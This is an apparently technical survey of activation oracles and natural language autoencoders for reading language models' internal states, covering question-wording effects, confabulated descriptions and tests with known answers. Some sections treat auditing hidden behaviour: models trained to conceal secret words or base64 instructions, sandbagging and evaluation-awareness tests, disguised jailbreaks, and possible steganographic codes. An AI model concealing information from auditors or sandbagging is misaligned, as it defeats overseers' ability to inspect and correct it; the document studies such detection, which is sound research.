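An activation oracle gives no reasons for its answers. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, address this by splitting the verbalizer in two. An encoder turns each activation $a$ into a few active concepts, and a decoder answers the question from those concepts alone:

$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

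The encoder works like an SAE's. For each token, TopK keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 concepts, and $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns them into a vector for the decoder, which is a fine-tuned copy of the target model. But training favours concepts that help the decoder predict text rather than ones that help reconstruct the activation. The encoder never receives the question, so the concepts it keeps don't depend on what is asked.

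Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers cut web passages into three pieces of 16 tokens. The target reads the first two pieces, the encoder compresses the activations from the second, and the decoder predicts the third. In one long run, nearly a third of the concepts stopped being used, so the researchers added a term to the loss that pulls unused concepts towards activations they almost match. This kept more than 90% of the concepts in use. In the second stage, the researchers freeze the encoder and train the decoder on questions about what the target assumes about its user, such as marital status.

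With enough training data, the concept decoder matched a LatentQA-style decoder on questions about user traits left out of training, even though the LatentQA decoder received the whole activation. Results were more mixed on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful instructions. When requests were disguised as part of a dream, the decoder recognised the harmful content 50% of the time, compared with less than 30% for every other method. For another disguise, removing the concept step more than tripled the decoder's success rate, so the 16 concepts evidently left out something important. The rates for all methods are also somewhat inflated, because wording affected the results so much that Huang and colleagues tried three versions of the question and reported the best one for each method and jailbreak.

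The design's advantage is that a person can check an answer against the active concepts. The researchers gave 50 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, which refused them, usually citing the user's safety. When they asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, about half of the answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that included legal contexts and responsibility.

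This is weaker support than it looks, because the same label also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept could be active on many harmless prompts. The question had also suggested that the assistant might be protecting itself. A second example is more convincing. When Llama wrongly answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date concepts were active in over 90% of cases. Earlier work had corrected the same error by suppressing neurons related to dates.

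### How the wording changes the answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own question-answering oracles and found that simple rewordings raised or lowered scores by about 10 percentage points. For example, they compared "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" They trained the oracles on only one narrow set of questions, which probably made the problem worse.

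A small experiment by Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, found a much larger effect with the public oracle for Qwen3-8B. Jo asked Qwen whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. It nearly always recommended walking, although the car has to be there. Jo then took activations from 16 of these answers, including the words of the recommendation itself, and changed only the question to the oracle:

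| Question to the oracle | Correct answers out of 16 |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 |

A researcher who tried only the first question would have concluded that the activations didn't contain the recommendation. Jo suggests that yes-or-no and either-or questions work better because they resemble the oracle's training data.

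But an either-or question forces a choice, so Jo also asked the oracle the same question about activations from unrelated prompts, such as recipes and arithmetic. It answered "drive" in 19 of 23 cases. Because the oracle defaults to "drive", "walk" is the more informative answer. The oracle answered "walk" for activations taken just before the recommendation in 10 of the 16 runs where Qwen went on to recommend walking.

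But the oracle also answered "walk" in 5 of 6 runs that went on to recommend driving. Jo's interpretation is that Qwen initially favors walking and sometimes switches to driving late. The results would be equally consistent with the oracle tending to answer "walk" for any text about this car wash. Tests on unrelated prompts can't rule that out, and six runs are very few.

The order of the options can matter too. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to put a "§" in its response when it judged a prompt to be a test. They asked an oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment, and scored both orders to allow for a preference for one position. The best version of the question named deployment first and had a median AUC of 0.632 across four benchmarks. On the same question, the same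 model without the oracle's training scored 0.362, well below chance, so its answers tended to be reversed. With its own best version of the question, the untrained model reached 0.580, so the oracle's training added little.

For yes-or-no questions, the probabilities an oracle gives to "Yes" and "No" can be more informative than its answer. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report that Qwen oracles often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, meaning answers that bend to the user's opinion, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time. Yet when they ranked cases by how much probability it gave "Yes" relative to "No", its AUC was 0.83. This measure also changed less with the wording. The tendency to answer "No" can't explain every poor result, though. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, which describes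 tests on the larger Qwen3-32B, also used AUC for sycophancy and reports at most 0.60.

### Why a question invites a guess

Oracles sometimes give a reply that fits the form of the question but has invented content. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues questioned one of their oracles about a request to bypass electronic locks, it replied that users had chosen the name "C4YOURSELF" to be memorable, although the request had nothing to do with brand names. In the tests on Qwen3-32B, the oracle received activations from a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. When asked what information the model was missing, it named the number of fish caught on the first day, and when asked what alternatives the model was considering, it named the number of eggs laid by two hens.

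A simple formula helps to explain this. For a question $q$, an activation $a$ and a possible answer $y$, an ideal verbalizer would weigh the answers by

$$\Pr(y \mid q, a) \propto \Pr(y \mid q)\,\Pr(a \mid y, q) .$$

The first factor is how likely the answer is from the question alone, and the second is how well the activation fits that answer. A guess can then arise as follows:

1. The question names a property or limits the possible answers. "What information is missing?" takes for granted that something is missing.
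2. In training, nearly every question had a definite answer, so the verbalizer has had little practice at saying that it can't tell.
3. The activation may hold nothing about the property. The second factor is then the same for every answer and drops out.
4. The verbalizer gives whatever answer is most likely from the question, perhaps with details that match a topic it has picked up from the activation.

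The third step occurs in practice. In one of the Qwen3-32B tests, the target worked on problems that were either complete or lacked a key fact. The oracle reported missing information for 78% of the incomplete problems, but also for 59% of the complete ones. When the researchers used the same words from both versions, the difference disappeared. In another test, they asked the oracle which number the target was about to produce for various sums. It repeatedly answered "10" or "12", although the true answers included −8,369 and 138.

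Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss a case where the choice of question would matter. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to a message in English, apparently because it took the user for a Russian speaker. Someone with that suspicion could ask an oracle either of these questions:

- *Leading:* "Does the model think the user is Russian?"
- *Neutral:* "What does the model represent about the user?"

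Suppose, with invented numbers, that the oracle answers yes to the leading question for 90% of activations that encode a Russian user and 60% of those that don't. A yes then multiplies the odds that an activation encodes a Russian user by only $0.9/0.6 = 1.5$, which raises a prior probability of 10% to about 14%. Suppose also that its answer to the neutral question mentions Russian for 30% of the activations that encode a Russian user and 1% of the others. A mention then multiplies the odds by 30, which raises the same 10% to about 77%.

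In this example, though, the neutral question misses 70% of the real cases, and the car-wash results suggest that neutral questions can miss a lot. It seems best to start with neutral questions and use leading ones only with controls. One control is to ask the same question about unrelated activations, to learn the oracle's default answer. Another is to ask it about activations known to contain the answer, because without that check, a failure to find the answer elsewhere is hard to interpret.

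### Better questions for training

The tests on Qwen3-32B also showed that 49.4% of the oracle's answers were vague or generic, such as saying that a model doing a sum was uncertain about its calculations. Bauer and colleagues changed the training in four ways to try to reduce both vagueness and invention. They measured the results on AObench, a set of tests they built for the purpose, with scores adjusted so that 0 is chance performance.

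Replacing the LatentQA questions produced the largest gain, raising the AObench score from 0.244 to 0.310 on its own. For the new questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The oracle had to answer it using activations from the first part. Sonnet had instructions to choose questions that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Some incentive to guess must remain, because Sonnet can't see whether an activation contains the answer.

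The other changes had smaller effects. Using the target's own writing instead of web pages for context prediction raised the original score to 0.274. Taking activations from five neighbouring layers around 62% of the way through the model, instead of from the halfway layer, added about 0.05. Doubling the strength of the inserted vector added little overall but raised the score for avoiding invented claims from 79% to 85%.

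Together, the four changes brought the AObench score to 0.435. The score for specific answers rose from a very low 0.076 to 0.205. Invention at first got worse with the new questions, which the researchers attribute to the oracle making more specific claims that could be wrong. They call the gains in ability marginal and the gains in ease of use substantial, and say the improved oracles still invent things frequently.

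### Habits and blind spots from training

More training on context prediction can make an oracle worse at answering questions, even if it is later trained to answer them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained some oracles only to reproduce the text before an activation, and then trained them to answer questions. On one test, oracles that had seen two or three million examples in the first stage tried to reproduce the preceding text instead of answering the question. Oracles with less first-stage training did not fail this way.

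Training can also teach an oracle *not* to report something. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The five words were "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book". They then trained oracles on activations from these copies, using the standard questions. One might expect an oracle trained on the "leaf" model to be especially good at finding "leaf". For models trained only on the hinting task, the opposite happened:

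| Oracle trained on activations from | Secret word recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| The original Qwen model | 94% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% |

The blind spot is specific to the word. When a model had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

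The information still reached the oracle. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, could identify the secret word from the oracle's late layers far more often than chance. Removing the oracle's trained changes from layers 18 to 23 restored the word's probability the most. The oracle had therefore learned to leave the word out of its answers, probably because every training activation carried a trace of "leaf" but hardly any of the correct answers involved leaves, so ignoring the trace would have reduced its errors.

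The evidence comes from one small model and five words. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse rather than give hints, because all the oracles did worse on those models. Bersia and Gaintseva describe inserting the activations at layer 18, much later than in the original method, which may affect the size of the blind spot.

Even so, the result suggests that training a new oracle on the suspect model may hide the property the auditor is looking for, though it seems the obvious way to read the model accurately. An oracle trained on an earlier version is safer if that version lacked the property, but the auditor may not be able to confirm that. Testing the new oracle on other planted secrets wouldn't reveal the problem, since it can recover those and still miss the suspect model's.

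## Training descriptions by reconstructing the activation

An activation oracle learns from questions whose answers researchers already know, so its training covers only properties that they can plant or label. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) does not need known answers. One model describes an activation in words, a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone, and training adjusts both to bring the rebuilt vector closer to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026. *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (Chalnev, 2026) had independently described a very similar design two months earlier. Chalnev compares it to translating a text into another language and back, which should roughly recover the original. Tennenholtz and colleagues had used such a round trip to check descriptions of films, but an NLA uses it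 as the training signal.

### From activation to text and back

The target model itself never changes. For one activation, the round trip goes as follows:

1. The researchers run the target on a text and record the activation at one token, usually about two thirds of the way through the layers. They rescale it to length 1, which keeps its direction and discards its size.
2. The verbalizer, a full copy of the target, receives a fixed prompt asking for a description of a vector. The activation, multiplied by a constant, takes the place of one token's embedding in that prompt.
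3. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages, up to a few hundred tokens in all.
4. The reconstructor, a copy of the target that stops at the layer the activation came from, reads this text inside a second fixed prompt. Its own activation at the last token goes through an affine map, which multiplies it by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector. The result is the reconstruction.

Šekrst and Geld explain that the last step needs the map because the two activations being compared lie in different regions of the same space. The reconstructor's activation is its state after reading a description, while the activation it has to match is the target's state in the middle of the original text. The map carries one region onto the other.

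The reconstructor must rebuild the activation from the description alone, without access to the original text or activation. An NLA uses an English description where a sparse autoencoder uses a list of feature strengths.

### Measuring the reconstruction

If $V$ is the verbalizer and $R$ the reconstructor, training minimises the average squared distance between each activation $h$ and its reconstruction:

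$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\,\|h - R(z)\|_2^2\,\big]$$

The inner average is over the descriptions $z$ that the verbalizer might write for $h$. The raw loss is hard to interpret, because activations that are all alike are easy to reconstruct. Researchers therefore report the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), which compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$:

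$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\|h - \bar{h}\|_2^2}$$

Suppose there are only two activations, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Their average is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and guessing it gives a squared error of 0.5 for each. If the reconstructor returns $(0.8, 0.6)$ for the first, the error is $0.2^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.40$. If it returns $(0.28, 0.96)$ for the second, the error is 0.08. The loss is the average of the two errors, 0.24, and the FVE is $1 - 0.24/0.5 = 0.52$. The FVE is negative if the reconstructions have a higher loss than guessing the average activation every time.

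FVE figures from different projects are not always comparable. The model card *nanoNLA gemma4 rl* warns that another common choice of baseline would raise its FVE by about 10 percentage points. Even with the same formula, FVE is a poor way to compare NLAs for different target models. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than those for Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, but its descriptions did best on four of the five tests that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran.

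### Why the two models learn differently

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression to predict the original activation from the description. Its output is numerical and changes smoothly with its weights, so each training step can move the weights in the direction that reduces the error.

The verbalizer's weights affect the reconstruction error only through the words it writes. A small change to the weights makes some words slightly more likely, but words are discrete, so the gradient of the error can't be passed back through them. Training therefore uses reinforcement learning, in which the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation and those with lower error become more likely. Suppose it writes three descriptions of the activation on "bank" in the canoe sentence, with reconstruction errors of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The average is 0.5, so the update makes the first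 description more likely and the third less likely. Comparing descriptions of the same activation keeps the verbalizer from being rewarded just because an activation was easy to reconstruct.

Both updates happen in each step. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained an NLA for the small model Qwen3-8B for 500 steps, using 256 activations per step and eight descriptions of each activation, or about a million descriptions in total. For the larger Gemma 3 27B, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

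Because the verbalizer and the reconstructor are trained together, they can develop their own conventions. If a phrase happens to improve the reconstruction, training will make the verbalizer use it more often and the reconstructor rely on it more. The information the reconstructor takes from the phrase may not match what a human reader would understand by it.

### The warm start

Training is unstable if both models begin as plain copies of the target. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, and reinforcement learning can only reinforce whichever outputs best help reconstruct the activation, even if they are nonsense. In some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

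Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models with supervision. They cut texts off at random points and show each one to Claude Opus 4.5, which lists the four or five features a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. The last item must describe the very end of the text. The verbalizer then learns to produce the list from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list.

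One of these texts is about a purge at the Korean royal court and breaks off at "Annals of the Jos". Claude's list included the need to finish the dynasty's name, the formal style of a chronicle and the chance of quoted dialogue. These are sensible guesses, but Claude made them from the text alone, without seeing the activation. The researchers acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness", since it asks Claude to imagine another model's processing, and that this introduces biases they have not studied carefully. They tried to limit the effect of these biases by using mostly web-like text instead of conversations with an assistant.

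The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of reinforcement learning steps adds about the same amount.

During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its starting style. With $V_0$ for the verbalizer after the warm start, the quantity to maximise is

$$-\log \|h - R(z)\|_2 \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(V \,\|\, V_0),$$

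according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. The first term rewards a small error. They added the logarithm for technical reasons that no longer apply, and informal experiments suggest that the writing is better without it at the same FVE. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

Suppose that at some point in a description the starting verbalizer would write "river" or "water" with a probability of 0.5 each, and the trained one would write "river" with a probability of 0.9 and "water" with 0.1. The divergence is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$. If the trained verbalizer instead puts 0.9 on a meaningless string that had a starting probability of 0.001, and leaves 0.1 for everything else, the divergence is about 5.9. The penalty therefore strongly discourages gibberish. It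 does very little to discourage a false statement in good English, because the starting verbalizer would have given "a fishing trip" about the same probability as "a boating trip".

The descriptions keep the style the verbalizer learned in its warm start. The Claude summaries used for the warm start are short paragraphs with topic headings, and the descriptions still have that layout at the end of training, so the layout is not evidence about the activation. Chalnev used a different warm start, which combined LatentQA questions with predicting nearby tokens, and got descriptions that were mostly guesses about the surrounding text. Chalnev suspects that the round trip reinforces whichever tendency the verbalizer starts with.

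### What the loss leaves out

The loss only compares two vectors, so it does not depend on whether the text is true or readable. Šekrst and Geld argue that a successful reconstruction therefore shows only that the description identifies the activation, as a licence plate identifies a car without describing it.

In Chalnev's tests, the vector rebuilt from a description was closest to the correct original, out of a pool of 1,000 activations, 95.7% of the time. Yet for a text in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one token's description was about Sarah giving away marbles. The reconstructor may have learned that "Sarah" and "marbles" can stand for any woman and any small countable objects. Such a description would allow accurate reconstruction while misleading anyone who read it. Chalnev therefore treats the 95.7% as confirmation that activations can be recovered from their descriptions, not that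 the descriptions are good.

A true and informative statement can also earn nothing. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, consider a perfect reconstructor whose output, like the activation, has length 1. Its lowest possible expected error for a description $z$ is

$$2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|_2 ,$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the activations that could have led to that description. Suppose that an activation points up, down, left or right with equal probability. The average of the four directions is zero, so the error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but left and right also average to zero, and the error is still 2. Real activations are unlikely to be this symmetrical, so the example proves that the gap exists without showing how much information falls into it.

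### Private codes and copied text

The verbalizer could get a good reconstruction from a useless description in two ways. It could write in a private code that only the reconstructor can interpret, which researchers call *steganography*. It could also copy out the input, and the reconstructor could recompute the activation from that text because it is a copy of most of the target model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a code by rewriting finished descriptions and measuring how much the FVE dropped. They paraphrased the text, shuffled its bullet points and translated it into French, which should break a code that relied on particular words or their order. The FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow over the course of training. It fell much more when they removed contradictory claims or compressed the description to two or three sentences. The researchers point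 out that both of these rewrites delete information, so a lower FVE is expected.

This is good evidence against a code in the wording, but it doesn't rule out one in the content. If the verbalizer mentioned marbles whenever a text involved counting, the mention would survive translation into French, and the reconstructor could still use it. Removing contradictions made the reconstruction worse, which fits this possibility because it suggests that some of the contradictory material was helping. However, the rewrite may also have deleted accurate claims.

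Descriptions sometimes quote the input word for word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a description can't reproduce all of the input, because it has fewer than 500 tokens and many of the training texts are longer. But a description may be able to reach a high FVE by doing little more than repeating the last few words. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of each text, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. That is within the range of 0.6 to 0.8 that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report for full descriptions, though the comparison is rough because the target models differ.

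The standard NLA's descriptions in that study shared an average run of only 2.8 consecutive tokens with the source text, compared with 11.2 for a version that received the activations from 12 neighbouring positions. The second version's test scores were not much worse, so Bazzani and Mossing don't consider the overlap a serious problem yet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that enough further training could cause either failure.

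### One description, part by part

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and applied the NLA to the line break that followed. At that point the model had not written the second line, which turned out to be "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The description has five parts:

| What the description claims | How it compares with the input |
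|---|---|
| A comic poem in which someone "grabbed the carrot and ate it quick" | It is a poem about a carrot, but nobody eats the carrot |
| Playful verse under the header "Foolish poetry!" | The tone is about right, but the header is wrong |
| Amateur writing, with a request for help with rhymes and the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" | Neither the request nor the phrase occurs |
| The second line of a two-line joke about a hungry rabbit | It is the first line of the couplet, and no rabbit has appeared |
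| The last token is "rabbit" and a line break, and "He was a hungry rabbit" or "That silly habit" may follow | The line break is there, but the word before it is "it" |

The claims about the header, the jacket and the last word are all false, which anyone with the input can check. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, uses the white jacket as its example of an invented detail. The broad claims about genre and subject are correct. Claims about what comes next can be checked against what the model went on to write, and "rabbit" was right.

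The interesting claim is that the model already represented "rabbit" at the end of the first line, but the input can't settle whether this is true. The word appears in all five parts of the description, but they are not five separate pieces of evidence, because the verbalizer writes each part after reading the ones before. The correct prediction doesn't settle the claim either, because a verbalizer that picked up only a carrot, a rhyme and "grab it" could have inferred "rabbit" by itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the claim by editing the description and steering the model with the result, which is much better evidence.

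### Tests with known answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests to find out whether better reconstruction brings better descriptions. In each test, they knew what the activation should encode, and a grader used the description to try to answer a question. The subjects include properties of the text, how the text continues, user traits such as gender or occupation, hints in exam questions, and *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately gives a worse answer than it could.

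In the hint test that Bazzani and Mossing describe, the model reads about 30 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square marking one option. The square is either always on the correct option or always on a wrong one, and the description has to reveal which.

Scores rose during training on all five tests and for all three Claude models, but some of the gains were small. The NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on classifying properties of the text, so it had most of its final score after the warm start, when the verbalizer had only learned to imitate Claude's summaries. The researchers suggest that the missing information may not be in the activation, that it may be hard to put into words, or that the test may be noisy. They also say that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five tests. The scores are useful for comparing NLAs, but they don't show that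 an NLA reveals anything a reader of the text would miss.

Percentages of this kind may understate the improvement. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and used a more demanding comparison. For a text such as "Alice lent Bob a book", they asked a judge model who lent the book, giving it either the right description or the description of a near-twin, "Bob lent Alice a book". At the end of the warm start, the correct answer was typically 2 to 3 times as probable with the right description as with the near-twin's. This ratio rose to between 3 and 11 within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. The descriptions were becoming more specific to their texts, not just better at conveying the topic. But the share of unsupported claims also rose over the same training.

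More training improves the descriptions in some ways and worsens them in others. Bazzani and Mossing tracked a wider set of tests over 500 steps, and every score improved sharply in the first 100. After that, the descriptions kept getting better at revealing a secret word that the target had learned to hide, but got worse at naming a method the target might have used on a maths problem and at showing when a passage of prose was written. The reconstructions were still improving during this time. Bazzani and Mossing think that details that help reconstruction more may be replacing details that help it little.

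They also made a harder version of the hint test, using only questions that the target got wrong. The task is to judge whether the misleading mark *caused* the error, which depends on what the target would have done without the mark, whereas the original test concerns a fact about the text. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 steps, and none of the researchers' changes to the method raised them substantially. The activation may hold little information about what the target would have done otherwise, in which case more training on reconstruction could not help.

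## Whether a description reports the activation or the describer's own knowledge

Suppose a target model reads "My name is Alice", and a verbalizer that receives its activations answers that Alice comes from England. The target may have learned this about a particular Alice, and the activations may encode it. Or the verbalizer may have read only the name from the activations and added England from its own associations. Nobody can tell which happened from the answer alone, and since most language models learn from much the same text, the answer will often be right in both cases.

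*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) uses an example like this to explain *privileged information*, which people can get by inspecting a model's internals but not by reading its input or prompting it. A description without privileged information may still be a useful summary, but an auditor could get the same information by giving the transcript to a good language model.

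### Matching the score without activations

Early tests of verbalizers mostly used common facts. For example, the target reads a phrase that mentions the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the currency. Li and colleagues took six sets of such questions, about currencies, dishes, athletes' sports and positions, products, and constellations. They compared the verbalizers with a *zero-shot baseline*, in which the same language model, with no extra training, reads the text and the question but receives no activation.

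| Method | What it receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | Activations from every position | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes (untrained) | One activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Zero-shot baseline | The text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The averages don't show how results varied by question. With Llama, the trained verbalizer beat the baseline on both questions about athletes but did worse on the one about dishes. The baseline's score is probably too low, because an answer counted only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens, and chat models often take longer than that to give one.

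This result is more about the tests than the verbalizers. If the input text alone is enough to score 0.64, a verbalizer's score of 0.64 is no evidence that it has privileged information. The verbalizer must still have used the activations, since it had no other access to the input, but it is unclear what it took from them.

The describer could have recovered the input text from the activation and based its description on that, a shortcut known as text inversion. To test whether this is feasible, Li and colleagues trained a copy of Llama to reconstruct the input from layer 15 activations. It reproduced the text almost perfectly when given the activations from every position. With only a single activation, it kept the gist but changed the details, turning "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "The team moved to their new stadium at Toyota Center in 2007", for example.

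They then gave an ordinary Llama model the question and the text recovered from all positions. The average over the six sets was again 0.64. A verbalizer could therefore reach its score by recovering the input and answering from general knowledge, although the experiment doesn't prove that it works this way. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes of the public Qwen3 oracles to this shortcut, which their training on nearby tokens encourages.

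A verbalizer's answer can also come from the wording of the question. Li and colleagues asked the trained verbalizer about a New Zealand coin in a question that presented the wrong currency as certain, and its answer was that the official currency was "indeed the Shekel".

### Facts that only the target has learned

A better test needs facts that the target has learned and the verbalizer hasn't. For this, Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a set of 72 made-up people with six attributes each, such as country and favourite sport. They fine-tuned the target on 500 biographies and interviews per person. They then gave the target only "My name is" and the person's name, and asked a verbalizer that hadn't been trained on the biographies to supply the attributes.

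There are three versions of the data. In the first, the attributes suit the name. In the second, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, so the name is no longer a clue. In the third, the names and most of the attributes are invented words. These are the scores of the LatentQA verbalizer for Llama:

| Version | Example | Country | Food | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
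| Plausible | Mohammad Aziz, from Pakistan, likes cricket | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, from France, likes skiing | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Invented | Gravos Brixuna, from Veloria, likes Zephyrball | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The target had learned the invented facts. It correctly completed between 50% and 92% of sentences about these people, depending on the attribute.

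The shuffled results may be more informative than the zeros. "Zephyrball" wasn't in the verbalizer's vocabulary, so it might have been unable to name the sport even if the activation encoded it. "France" is a familiar word, so the same explanation can't account for the errors on the shuffled target. When Li and colleagues marked the verbalizer's answers for that target against the *original* attributes, its accuracy on country rose from 0.03 to 0.94. It was usually naming the country that suited the name, although the target had learned a different one.

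Patchscopes scored higher on the shuffled data, at 0.24 for sport and 0.27 for board games, but an answer counted as correct if any of 32 attempts, one for each layer of the verbalizer, contained it. When Li and colleagues gave an ordinary Llama model 32 attempts and no activations, it scored 0.19 on both.

They also ran the test in reverse, teaching the invented facts to the verbalizer and giving it activations from an ordinary Llama model. That model had never seen the facts, so a faithful verbalizer should have had nothing to report. The LatentQA verbalizer gave the invented answer in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute. In this version of the test, each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so guessing would succeed about a tenth of the time or slightly more. Most of the scores are well above chance, which suggests that the verbalizer recognised the name and supplied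 facts that the target model had never learned.

The main uncertainty is whether the activations contained the answers. A model can store a fact in its weights and retrieve it only when the text requires it, and "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't require a favourite sport. In a related experiment with 200 invented people, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the attributes from the target's activations. The probe averaged only about 0.25 on people left out of its training. If the activations didn't contain the answers, the verbalizer couldn't have read them there, but it still should not have answered "Pakistan".

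The study covers models of about 8 billion parameters and mostly uses question answering. The trained verbalizer is an early type that learned only from LatentQA. The results show that these verbalizers' descriptions often came from the verbalizers' own knowledge, and that the usual tests couldn't detect this. They don't rule out that other verbalizers can convey privileged information.

### Activation oracles on fine-tuned models

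Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with activation oracles, using their own version of the data with 100 people. They had trained each oracle only on activations from the original model, not the fine-tuned one. On the open models, the oracles were about 14% accurate, compared with about 5% for an untrained verbalizer. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle was 35% accurate.

Associations with the name shouldn't help here, because the attributes no longer suit the names. Guessing doesn't easily explain 14% accuracy either. Often only three to five of the 100 people shared an answer, so giving the same answer every time would be right about 3% to 5% of the time. The oracles therefore seem to have recovered some of what only the fine-tuned model had learned, but not much, since the target itself answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly. Giving the oracles the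 *original* model's activations for the same names would be a useful further control, because any remaining accuracy would come from guesswork.

The same study tested oracles on models that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of them were "taboo" models, fine-tuned from Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The activations came from prompts that don't mention the word, so recovering the prompt's text wouldn't reveal it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

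Another test gives weaker evidence. The target model receives a secret instruction in its prompt, written in base64, and follows it without revealing it. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method. But many language models can read base64, so an oracle that recovered the encoded text could in principle decode it without relying on the target's decoding.

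An evaluation also has to rule out prompting as a way to get the same information, because information isn't privileged if the target can be made to reveal it. The oracles matched or beat the best prompting method on two of three secret-keeping tests. On the third, they did worse than that method, which simply had the target complete a user message beginning with words like "The secret is".

### The same text, three different words

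If a taboo model's reply hints at tides and the night sky, a verbalizer that recovers the reply can guess "moon" from the hints. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, ruled this out with a comparison. They made twelve taboo models by fine-tuning each of four open models to hide "moon", "ship" or "snow". They described every position in the transcripts with the public NLA verbalizers for the four original models, without retraining the verbalizers. The descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions.

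The comparison uses only activations at the tokens of the chat template and the user's message, which are identical for the three versions of each model and contain none of the secret words. At these positions, the descriptions named the model's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time and another version's word at most 2.8% of the time. Text inversion can't explain this difference, because the text was the same for all three versions. The verbalizer's own knowledge can't explain it either, because the same verbalizer described all three and had never learned which secret word belonged to which model.

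This is the clearest evidence so far that a verbalizer can report something in the target's activations that is not in its input. Even with the least favourable figures, a description is $12/2.8 \approx 4.3$ times as likely to name a word when the model is hiding it as when it is not. If an auditor thought there was a 5% chance that the word was "moon", one mention would raise that to about 18%. Mentions at other positions would raise it further, but by less than if they were independent, because neighbouring activations resemble each other.

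Shared weights do help the verbalizer read the altered activations. The verbalizer began as a copy of the original model, and fine-tuning changed that model only slightly, so the altered activations were still close to ones the verbalizer had learned to read. The method works without retraining the verbalizer because of this similarity, so it is limited to cases where the similarity holds.

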